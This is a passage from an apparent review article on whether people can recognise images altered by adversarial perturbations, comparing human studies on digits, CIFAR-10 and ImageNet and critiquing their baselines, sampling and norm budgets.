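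To set a baseline, 74 people looked at 222 unaltered digits. They recognised 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly. Another 184 people looked at 1,707 pictures in which the attack had turned varying numbers of pixels white. When it had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 out of 784), participants recognised 95% of the pictures as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that threshold, they named 71% correctly.

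Noise below the threshold of 112 changed pixels lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and noise above it by 24. Most successful attacks stayed well below the threshold. They changed 32 pixels on average, and Carlini and Wagner's later attack changed only about 16 when the target label was chosen at random. The 90% accuracy is an average over all digits with up to 112 changed pixels, so people may well do better on digits with so few changes.

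In another test, the attack changed each pixel by less than the full brightness range. Participants named the altered digits about as well as the originals when the change was at most 70% of that range.

A person can read a digit despite seeing white specks scattered over it, so correct answers don't show that people cannot perceive the perturbation, as Papernot and colleagues conclude. Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, measured both recognition and perceived similarity. They took the most heavily altered digits from a collection made with the same attack, and asked 300 people to name single digits and to rate the similarity of pairs from 0 to 10. Participants correctly named 96.8% of the clean digits and 94.2% of the altered ones, and the amount of change had no significant effect on how well they named the digits. But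 the more the attack had changed a digit, the less similar to the original they rated it, so they evidently noticed the changes.

A second group of 300 people looked at digits altered by the one-step gradient method, and their accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.7%. These pictures contained much more noise than is needed to fool a digit classifier. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, the absolute changes in a picture added up to 296 on average. That is 0.38 for each of the 784 pixels, or 96 brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack needed an average of only 33 levels.

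Harding and colleagues quote 97.4% and 95.3% from the earlier survey as results for altered digits, but they are the results for clean ones. This mistake makes the attack seem to have had no effect on recognition.

### Accepting the model's wrong label

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, instead asked people whether a network's label was "relevant" for an image. They added weak noise to photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, in at most ten steps of 0.001 each. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, no value changed by more than 2.6 brightness levels. The noise reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-101 network from 77.3% to 8.0%. Five Mechanical Turk workers then saw each picture with the network's label and answered yes or no. They agreed with 22% of the labels.

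A worker can accept the wrong label and still know what the photograph shows, so people did not necessarily fail to recognise the subject in 22% of the pictures. In one example, the network labels a jeep an ambulance after the attack, but the jeep has a red cross on it, so a worker might reasonably find both labels relevant. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label even if it shows several things, so "wing" counts as an error for a photograph of an airliner. The question also suggests the wrong label to workers, who might not have thought of it if they had been asked to name the subject themselves.

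When the network mislabelled unaltered photographs, at least four of the five workers accepted its label in 58% of cases. In the adversarial test, at least four of the five accepted its label in about 17% of cases. People therefore found the attack's labels much less plausible than the network's usual errors, as one would expect if the original subject was still easy to see.

Even 17% may be too high. Stock and Cisse explain that only pictures the network labelled correctly needed an attack, so the 92% error rate after the attack seems to include the 23% of pictures that the network had mislabelled without any noise. If workers also judged those pictures and accepted their labels at the usual rate, those pictures would account for 13 of the 15 percentage points by which the workers' answers lowered the error rate. Workers would then have accepted the wrong label for only about 3% of the pictures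 that the attack had changed.

A direct control would be to show workers the clean photograph with the same wrong label. If, say, 20% of them accepted "ambulance" for the unaltered jeep, the noise would account for only 2 of the 22 percentage points.

### 2,629 pictures that fooled a leading model

Adversarially trained models need larger perturbations, so attacks on them are the most likely to make the subject unrecognisable. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues investigated why even the best of these models failed on more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures when perturbations were limited to the usual 8 levels. They trained a network on 500 million pictures, most of them computer-generated. It correctly labelled 93.68% of the 10,000 clean test pictures, and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination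 of four attacks. This was a new record, but the model still failed on 2,629 pictures.

Three members of the research team labelled both the altered and clean versions of all 2,629 pictures. They chose from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, had no time limit, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. Their average accuracy was about 64% on the altered pictures and about 25 percentage points higher, or roughly 89%, on the clean ones. Each person scored at least 21 percentage points lower on the altered pictures.

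Bartoldson and colleagues then estimated how many pictures no longer fitted their original label, using GPT-4 as a fourth judge. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four judges named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, which is 28% of the 2,629 and 7.3% of the whole test set.

For about 280 of the invalid pictures (39%), most participants made the same mistake as the model. These pictures seemed to show something else, such as a dog where the original showed a horse. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

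### Why the clean baseline has to be subtracted

The three participants mislabelled 36% of the altered pictures, but they also mislabelled some of the clean ones. The average participant's errors break down roughly as follows:

| | Pictures | Share of the 2,629 | Share of all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled when altered | 954 | 36% | 9.5% |
| Mislabelled when clean | about 300 | 11% | 3.0% |
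| Difference, attributable to the noise | about 660 | 25% | 6.6% |

After accounting for the baseline, the noise stopped people from recognising the subject in about one in fifteen test pictures. The figure would seem to be almost one in ten without that adjustment.

The count of 727 invalid pictures has the same weakness, since the rule uses only the altered versions. Some CIFAR-10 pictures are so blurry that people can't name even the clean versions, and these would count as invalid without any noise. A stricter rule would count a picture as having lost its label only if people could name the clean version.

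### Why testing only the model's failures biases the sample

The model had failed on all 2,629 pictures, so they were not a random sample of altered pictures, and this distorts a comparison. In an invented example, observers A and B each name 75% of altered pictures correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If an experimenter tests B only on the pictures that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them and B scores 75%, even though the two are equally good. Testing A only on B's mistakes would reverse the scores.

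Adding B's correct answers to A's is also misleading, because the total is higher than either observer can score alone. A answered correctly for 75% of all pictures, and B for three quarters of the remaining 25%, which makes 75% + 18.75% = 93.75%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 90.46% by adding the 7,371 pictures that the model got right to the average of 1,675 that people got right among the rest. This assumes that people would name all 7,371 correctly, so Bartoldson and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. If people named 97% of them correctly, overall human accuracy would be 88%.

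The 64% is also misleading as a general measure of recognition, because it comes from the pictures on which the attack worked best, and their originals were probably harder than average. The model's clean accuracy implies that it mislabelled about 632 test pictures before any attack, nearly a quarter of the 2,629. To measure how well people recognise pictures with noise of 8 levels, an experimenter should sample at random from all the altered pictures, including those that failed to fool the model.

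Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This introduces a further bias, because people had got most of the removed pictures wrong, so their score was bound to rise.

### Whether a model could reach 100% at 8 levels

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists the same type of model by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

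 That paper appeared in June 2026, so the best robust accuracy at 8 levels was then still the 73.71% from 2024.

The survey suggests that a model could reach 100% accuracy only by keeping the original label on the roughly 7% of test pictures where people think it no longer fits. That share is slightly lower after subtracting the baseline for clean pictures. A model that judged the test pictures exactly as people do would score around 90%.

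Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar limit by a separate route. They trained many networks of different sizes and fitted a formula to the model's loss, a measure of its error:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. With perfectly realistic training pictures, E was 0.48. A second fitted formula converts loss into accuracy, and gives 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 = 0.898, or about 90%.

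The close match with the 90.46% for people is partly luck, because an alternative version of the loss formula put E at 0.52, which converts to 87%, and the figure for people is an upper bound. Both methods still give figures well below 100%. Reaching even the human level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

A score of 100% is still mathematically possible. If no two photographs with different labels were within 16 levels of each other, a program could give every picture within 8 levels of a test photograph that photograph's label. But it would then label some pictures as horses that people see as dogs. With changes of up to 8 levels allowed, a perfect score on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor goal for anyone who wants a model to label pictures as people do.

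The exact ceiling also depends on the model under attack, because the attack tailors its noise to that model. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figures don't measure how well people would do against noise designed to fool people, and images built to change the label people give can mislead them far more often.

People and the model made the same mistake on about 280 pictures, but Reznik, Sipper and Lapid (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that robust models are poor substitutes for human participants. They used four robust classifiers to predict which category individual participants had chosen. The classifiers were right 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance, while the majority answer of other participants was right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. GPT-4 would also have been a poor substitute in the CIFAR-10 survey, since it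 named only 44% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 64% for people.

### Photographs under obvious masks

People can also recognise the subject under obvious changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, covered photographs with a seven-by-seven grid of coloured hexagons, each containing a smaller hexagon. They varied the mask's opacity from 0 to 128 out of 255. At 128, the mask is half opaque and can change a pixel value by up to about 128 levels, 16 times the usual budget.

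Six people classified 25 photographs at each opacity, with ten classes to choose from and no time limit. These are their results next to those of two networks, one of which had trained on pictures with similar masks:

| Opacity | People | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% |

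People lost only 7 points even with the heaviest mask, while the ordinary network lost 74. In Zimmerli and colleagues' results, the network trained on masks did slightly better than people at opacities of 64 and 96, which contradicts their conclusion that people were more robust than every model at every opacity.

Random noise has to be very strong before people stop recognising the subject. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked people to tell ten breeds of dog apart in noisy photographs. In preliminary tests, people still did well when the noise had a standard deviation of 100 brightness levels, so the main experiment went up to 200. Visible noise is therefore weak evidence that people can no longer recognise the subject. Recognition depends more on whether the noise changes the features people use to identify the subject,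 and noise tailored to an adversarially trained model seems to do this more often.

### Sample sizes, picture sizes and answer formats

The naming surveys differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Survey | People | Pictures | Answer | Correct, clean | Correct, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, below the threshold | 184 (74 for clean) | Digits, 28 by 28 | Any digit | 95.3% | 90% |
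| Harding and colleagues, saliency-map attack | 300 | Digits, 28 by 28 | Any digit | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Harding and colleagues, one-step attack | 300 | Digits, 28 by 28 | Any digit | 97.8% | 82.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 3 | CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | One of ten classes | about 89% | 64% |
| Zimmerli and colleagues, heaviest mask | 6 | ImageNet photographs | One of ten classes | 100% | 93.3% |

The mask survey collected only 150 answers per opacity, and the 93.3% rate means that ten of them were wrong. If the answers were independent, the true rate would probably lie between 88% and 96%. The real uncertainty is larger because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

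The CIFAR-10 survey used 2,629 pictures, so chance differences between pictures hardly matter, but three people can't represent people in general, especially since all three belonged to the research team and knew the dataset. Each also labelled 5,258 pictures, whereas Fazlija and colleagues limited each SCOOTER participant to 106 and placed all six attention checks in the first three quarters so that tiredness would not cause people to fail them.

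One careless participant can distort a small survey. Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people and excluded one who named only 8% of the clean photographs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. The other 14 averaged 92.9%, and including that person would have lowered the average to about 87%. Testing people on clean photographs therefore helps to catch careless participants as well as to correct for hard pictures.

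The small size of the pictures probably explains part of the large drop in recognition on CIFAR-10. In a 32-by-32-pixel picture, an animal's head may cover only a few dozen pixels, so small changes to a few edges can make it look like something else. But the CIFAR-10 survey also used noise tailored to a robust model, and no survey here varied picture size and model type separately. The CIFAR-10 result shouldn't be applied to large photographs without a new test.

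Lucky guesses also raise the scores when people choose from a list of answers. If people who don't recognise the subject pick at random from *k* options, the share who do recognise it is (score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*). For the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, this gives (0.637 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 60% instead of 64%. The correction is small with ten options, but it should be larger if people can rule some out.

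The order of the pictures matters too, because people who have already seen the clean version can fill in missing details from memory. Dodge and Karam therefore showed the most distorted version of each photograph first. Participants in the CIFAR-10 survey also labelled each altered picture before its clean version.

Similarity ratings are a poor substitute for asking people to name the subject, because a dog recoloured purple looks very different from the original photograph but is still obviously a dog. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) used similarity ratings to check whether unrestricted attacks preserve the original subject. The scores ranged from 0.19 for NCF, which recolours parts of a picture, to 0.97 for one version of the paper's own attack.

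None of the naming surveys used large photographs with the smallest perturbations that fool an ordinary model. The surveys of whether people notice the noise provide indirect evidence about these images. If people can't tell an altered picture from its original when they see both, they should be able to name one as well as the other, although brief-viewing experiments test for subtler effects on their choices. Guo and colleagues' participants couldn't tell the two apart even when the noise was stronger than the minimum. People can often see the noise needed to fool adversarially trained models, so only a direct test can show whether they still recognise the subject in those images.

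## Small changes that remove or replace the subject

The noise in the recognition surveys came mostly from attacks designed to fool a model, and any effect on people was a by-product. Searching for small perturbations that change an image's content is a harder test of the assumption that such perturbations leave it intact. Several research groups have deliberately altered pictures, within a norm budget, so that people see a different subject or can't make one out.

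### Changes of equal size with opposite effects on people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran three online studies with 399 participants in all, one study each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant named the subject of 25 small pictures, choosing from ten labels, and saw only one of three kinds:

- **clean** pictures
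- **attacked** pictures, altered to fool an adversarially trained network but not people
- **misleading** pictures, altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people.

The L0 study used 75 handwritten digits. The saliency-map attack fooled the network on 68 of them and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the misleading version, a member of the research team redrew the digits in a photo editor while checking the network's output. This changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784.

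The other two studies used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures each, and a program made both altered versions. It kept both within the same norm limit, but steered the attacked pictures towards a high score on the similarity measure SSIM and the misleading ones towards a low score.

| Norm and size of the change | Clean, named correctly | Attacked | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4.9% (attacked) or 4.5% (misleading) of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
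| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 25.5 brightness levels | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Participants named almost none of the redrawn digits correctly, although the attack had changed slightly more pixels without harming recognition. Their average confidence was still 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for clean digits, so they evidently saw a different digit clearly. Confidence fell to about 3 for the misleading colour pictures, which suggests that many of these no longer showed anything clearly.

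The budgets for the colour pictures were large. An L2 norm of 6 on a 32 by 32 picture typically changes each value by about 28 brightness levels. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L2 limit for imperceptible changes, so they picked 6 by trial and judged it reasonable because 89% was not significantly below 93%. But that comparison measures whether people recognise the subject, and many of them would probably have noticed a change of 28 levels.

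### Why nearness is neither necessary nor sufficient

An adversarial example is usually required to be within a distance ε of the original. This condition would be *necessary* for similarity if every picture that looks similar to the original met it, and *sufficient* if every picture that met it looked similar.

A small distance from the original isn't necessary for an image to stay recognisable, as the shifted white square showed. Sharif and colleagues give two photographic examples from earlier work, a dog and a horse that are still easy to recognise after a slight rotation and shift. At least 98% of the colour values changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.8.

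The condition isn't sufficient either. The misleading pictures had an L2 distance of only 6, yet people named little more than half of them correctly. Any L2 limit high enough to include the rotated dog would also include them.

A stricter limit might rule out every change that misleads people, as Sharif and colleagues acknowledge, but it would also rule out more harmless changes. Replacing the norm with SSIM doesn't solve the problem. They found that two photographs of different animals scored 0.89 out of 1, while the horse and its rotated copy scored only 0.36.

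### Digits that change while the model's label stays the same

Sharif and colleagues counted the network's label for a redrawn digit as wrong if it differed from the original label. But if someone turns a 3 into a 5, "5" is the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the opposite failure, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example, where people see a new digit but the model still gives the old label.

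Their L0 method uses no model of the kind under test:

1. Take a digit, say an 8, and collect all training digits with other labels.
2. Shift, rotate, slant and resize these slightly, which doesn't change what they are, and pick the version closest to the 8. This might be a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of these clusters to the 8, and use a network trained to generate digits to judge which result looks most like a real digit of the new class.

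The last two steps halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful changes altered a mean of 26 pixels, about 3% of the picture. For L-infinity, the program blended the digit with one of another class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 of the brightness range (77 or 102 levels). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on the same new label:

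| Limit | Success, made by program | Success, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (mean of 26 pixels) | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, 77 levels | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 102 levels | 37% | 88% |

Unclear handwriting can't explain this, since everyone agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 clean digits. The gap between 37% and 88% shows that the program missed many possible changes, so its success rates understate how often a change within the budget can turn one digit into another.

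Tramèr and colleagues next checked how often models gave the new label, using only digits whose label had changed for people:

| Model | L0 | L-infinity, 77 levels | L-infinity, 102 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity budget of 77 levels | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The adversarially trained models agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did in every column. The clearest failure is the 0% agreement, because that model had learned to keep its label under any change of up to 77 levels, even when the change turned the digit into another one. Some other figures in the table come from changes that were larger than the model's training covered, or that were measured in a different norm.

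They also tested a model whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 102 levels could make it give a wrong label. On the 100 program-made digits at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess among ten labels. The proof is correct, but it depends on the assumption that the original label stays right for every change within the limit.

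### Why no single budget avoids both errors

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this problem arises with any norm that doesn't match human judgement:

1. For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class.
2. Some larger changes, such as a slight shift of the whole picture, leave the class as it was.
3. Suppose engineers train a model to keep its label under all changes up to a budget ε. If ε is no larger than ε*, the harmless larger changes fall outside the budget, and the model may still get those pictures wrong.
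4. If ε is larger than ε*, the budget includes a picture of something else, and the model learns to give it the old label.

The value of ε* also varies from picture to picture, so one budget for a whole dataset can be too small for some pictures and too large for others. It may vary between people too. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images generated at the boundary between a network's categories and meant to make different people see different things.

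A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone with a perfect measure could take one example of each class and give any new picture the label of the nearest example.

A model trained with too large a budget can still score well on ordinary tests. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an invented task. The true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +½ or −½, so a change of slightly more than ½ can reverse it. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in a tidied dataset it nearly always has the same sign as the label. On that dataset, a model that uses only x₂ is right almost every time, and no change of up to 0.99 can alter its answer. Its answer also stays the same when someone reverses x₁ and therefore the true label.

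MNIST's digits are all centred and straightened, which lets models rely on shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally. Training on shifted and rotated digits weakens such shortcuts, and models trained this way agreed with people more often. Those also trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

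### Photographs that people see as a different animal

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether small changes can also replace the subject of a large photograph. They added noise to 224-by-224-pixel images, using projected gradient descent on four versions of the network ResNet-50. One version was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

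119 Mechanical Turk workers took part. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the worker then had unlimited time to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The main tests used noise with an L2 norm of up to 30. At 30, each pixel value typically changes by about 20 brightness levels. For comparison, the median L2 distance between two unrelated photographs is about 130.

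At a norm of 30, the effect depended almost entirely on where the noise came from:

- Random noise hardly mattered. The error rate was 11.6% on clean pictures and 13.4% on noisy ones, according to the supplement to the paper's later version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.
- Noise made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's choices.
- Noise made with the network trained at a budget of 3 changed the category in about 90% of answers.
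- When the noise aimed at a particular wrong category, people chose that category about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 11%.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending a photograph from the target category into the image, within the same L2 limit. This did not make people choose the target more often, so the changes made using the robust network were much more efficient than blending.

The short display time does not seem to explain the errors. In a follow-up at a norm of 20, people made about as many errors when they saw the pictures for 800 milliseconds as for 100. These answers also may not be errors in the usual sense. If the noise has given a dog the claws and shell of a crab, "crab" may be the best description of the altered picture.

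Gaziv and colleagues did not ask whether people noticed that the pictures had been altered. Changes of around 20 levels are probably visible, since many people in the surveys spotted noise of 8 levels, but a viewer without the original might take the altered picture for a strange photograph of a crab.

A smaller change, with an L2 norm of 9 (about 6 levels per value), was enough for people to choose the target category in a tenth of cases. On clean pictures, each of the eight wrong categories would receive about 1.5% of answers if errors were spread evenly. A norm of 9 is within the range that researchers commonly use, since noise that uses a full L-infinity budget of 8 levels has an L2 norm of 12.2. This comparison is rough, because noise with an L2 limit can change some values by much more than 8 levels.

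People needed about twice as much noise as a robust network of the same type to be misled equally often. Their answers changed in the same direction as the network's, but the two don't necessarily classify pictures alike. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which pairs of robust networks disagreed, and showed them to 60 people. Seventeen robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

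### Pictures that a model still recognises and people don't

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual conditions by requiring the perturbation to be larger than a set minimum and the model to keep its correct label. The attack changes the picture in steps that make the model more confident in that label. Whenever the picture gets closer to the original than the minimum distance, the attack moves it back out to that distance.

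On CIFAR-10, the perturbations reached an L2 norm of 16, a typical change of 74 brightness levels per pixel value. The attacked network, a ResNet-18, still labelled every picture correctly. This is partly because Borji kept only pictures that the network labelled correctly, but the attack almost never failed.

Borji mainly used a second network, a VGG-11, as a stand-in for people. Its accuracy fell from 93% on clean pictures to 48.5% when the changes had an L2 norm of 16. As a control, Borji added random Gaussian noise of the same L2 norm to each picture, and the network's accuracy fell further, to 14.5%.

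Five people also took part in a pilot study. They could choose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or answer "cannot tell":

| L2 norm | Second network, attack | People, attack | Second network, random noise | People, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 93% | 85% | 93% | 85% |
| 5 | 80% | 63% | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 37% | 15% | 44% |
| 16 | 48.5% | 8% | 14.5% | 5% |

Borji concludes from the control that the gap between model and human comes from the structure of the perturbation, not from a general loss of information. The control does show that random noise of the same size is not equivalent to the attack. But random noise made the pictures harder to recognise than the attack did, so the size of the change is enough to explain why people failed. The structure explains why the attacked model did not fail as well.

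The second network was also a poor stand-in for people. It did better than they did on the attacked pictures and worse on pictures with moderate random noise. It also did much better on attacked pictures than on noisy ones, a difference that hardly appears in the human results.

The pilot's 260 answers are too few to settle the question. At a norm of 16, the 8% is one correct answer out of 12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 25%. The overall drop from 85% is too large to be chance, but the differences between attack and random noise are well within the margin of error.

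Borji's results also varied with the type of picture. A second network still recognised 94% of the most heavily altered handwritten digits. For ImageNet photographs, the stand-in was CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. At the largest setting, CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked pictures and 61% of those with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the stand-in recognised more of the attacked pictures than of those with random noise.

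These perturbations are large and obvious, unlike minimum-norm noise. They show that a model's correct answer is not evidence that people can still recognise the subject.

### How far the digit results carry over to photographs

A digit is unusually easy to replace because it consists of a few strokes on an empty background. Each pixel can also change by much more, 77 to 102 brightness levels compared with 4 or 8 in most work on colour pictures. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because nobody had trained models to withstand changes that large on any other kind of picture.

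The evidence from photographs supports the first part of their finding, that a change within a fixed norm budget can replace the subject, much better than the second. Gaziv and colleagues showed this for photographs with 119 participants. Tramèr and colleagues give their own example, in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch at an L2 norm of 19. They judge random noise of the same norm to be imperceptible. Any photograph with a small subject can be changed this way, because covering a small area adds little to the L2 norm of the change.

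The second part is that a robust model keeps the old label when the subject changes. Gaziv and colleagues don't show this for photographs, because they made noise that changed a robust network's answer, and it changed people's answers too.

CIFAR-10 provides indirect evidence. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) judged from example pictures that changes of 8 levels preserve the label, 16 sometimes alter it, and 32 often do. (The survey by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that even changes of 8 levels do not always preserve it.) When they raised the limit on changes in standard adversarial training from 8 to 16 levels, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 81% to 65%. They attribute the drop to pictures such as a frog altered to look partly like a deer but still labelled "frog" in training. This is plausible, but larger changes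 could also make training harder for other reasons.

For minimum-norm attacks, what matters is how these changes compare in size with the smallest ones that fool a model. The figures for ordinary models below are averages from Carlini and Wagner, from Rony and colleagues, and from Croce and Hein:

| Pictures and norm | Change that altered people's answers | Smallest found for an ordinary model | Ratio |
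|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L0 | 26 pixels | 16 pixels | 1.6 |
| Digits, L-infinity | 77 to 102 levels | 17 levels | 5 to 6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 25.5 levels | 1.5 levels | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | 0.21 | 29 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 30 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 79 to 94 |

The second column gives sizes at which researchers succeeded, not the smallest that would work, so the true ratios are lower. For photographs, the smallest perturbation that fools an ordinary model is still much smaller than one that would make the image show something else. For digits under an L0 limit, the two sizes are nearly the same, and whether people see the old digit or a new one depends only on which pixels are changed.

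Adversarial training narrows the gap. Croce and Hein needed an average of 83 levels to fool a digit model trained against L-infinity attacks. That is more than the 77 levels Tramèr and colleagues used to change what people saw in a fifth of the digits. For a CIFAR-10 model with the same kind of training, the average was about 6 levels, still a quarter of the 25.5 levels that Sharif and colleagues used.

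## Laboratory experiments on whether the noise sways people's judgements

Even when people still recognise the subject of an altered picture, the noise may influence them slightly. Someone who sees a vase might find one noisy copy a little more cat-like than another. Asking them to name the picture wouldn't reveal this, because they would say "vase" both times. To detect it, researchers either show the picture so briefly that people make mistakes, or ask a question that people can't answer just by recognising the subject, such as which copy looks more like a cat.

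### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 participants photographs for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions). Participants pressed one of two buttons to say whether the photograph showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each session used one of these pairs. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed each photograph so that people couldn't keep studying a lingering impression of it. At this speed people also misname some photographs without noise, so a small effect of the noise shows up as extra errors.

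An attacker can't compute a gradient for the human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer, the tendency of noise that fools one model to fool others. Transfer is stronger when the noise fools many models at once, so they computed noise that misled ten networks, with a fixed limit of 32 brightness levels on the change. They put a "retinal layer" in front of each network to imitate how human vision loses sharpness away from the point a person is looking at. This kept the attack from relying on fine detail that people can't see.

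The noise pushed each picture towards the other category in its pair, for example a cat towards "dog". Participants also saw clean pictures, and pictures with the same noise turned upside down. Most people did worst with the upright noise:

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with flipped noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
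| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Many participants took part in more than one group, so 38 people produced 91 results. In 61 of the 91, accuracy was lower with upright noise than with flipped noise. If orientation made no difference, this would be expected in about half of the results.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports the same data and gives the size of the effect. People made more errors with the adversarial noise than with the flipped noise, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Computer models did far worse. When Elsayed and colleagues tested their noise on two networks they had not used to make it, it succeeded on 57% to 89% of pictures, depending on the category and condition.

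### Why the flipped noise matters

Any strong noise makes a picture harder to identify, so lower accuracy on altered pictures than on clean ones could be due only to the strength of the noise, which was 32 levels. Turning the noise upside down controls for this, because it keeps the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms the same and changes only where each part of the noise falls on the picture. The flipped noise had little effect on networks, changing the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. If people make more errors with the upright noise than with the flipped noise, the likely reason is how the upright noise lines up with the picture.

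This still leaves two possibilities. The upright noise may make a cat look more like a dog, or it may just cover the details that identify a cat, such as the outline of the ears. Flipped noise would cover those details less well.

In a further condition, Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs towards "cat" or "dog" when they showed neither, such as a photograph of an aeroplane, and still offered only those two answers. The noise budget was slightly larger, at 40 levels. Neither answer was correct, so the noise could not work by hiding the correct one. Participants chose the category that the noise aimed at more than half the time, for all three pairs of categories. The effect was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

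Elsayed and colleagues chose this visible noise believing that people with unlimited time could still name the subject. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this on about 50 people using pictures of cats and dogs. Participants misidentified 13.5% of the pictures with upright noise and 8.9% of those with flipped noise. They could still name most of the animals, but the noise made them somewhat less accurate even without time pressure. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden details may explain part of the original result.

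### Asking which of two pictures is more cat-like

Veerabadran and colleagues then designed experiments with weaker noise and unlimited viewing time. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. Both versions plainly showed the same thing, so participants had no reason to prefer either one for its content. The limits on the noise were 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels.

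| What the photograph shows | The two versions | Question | People | Choices in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Altered to look more like a cat to networks, or less | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 53% to 55% |
| Something else | Altered towards "cat", or with the same noise mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 55% to 57% |
| Something else | Altered towards "cat", or towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (in other blocks, more truck-like?) | 389 | 55% to 57% |

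Cats and trucks are used here as examples of several categories, including dogs, birds and bottles. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average over all four budgets. Guessing would give 50%. Each participant answered 104 questions. Eight were questions with obvious answers, such as whether a clean image of a cat or a clean image of a dog looks more like a cat, and the experimenters excluded people who got them wrong.

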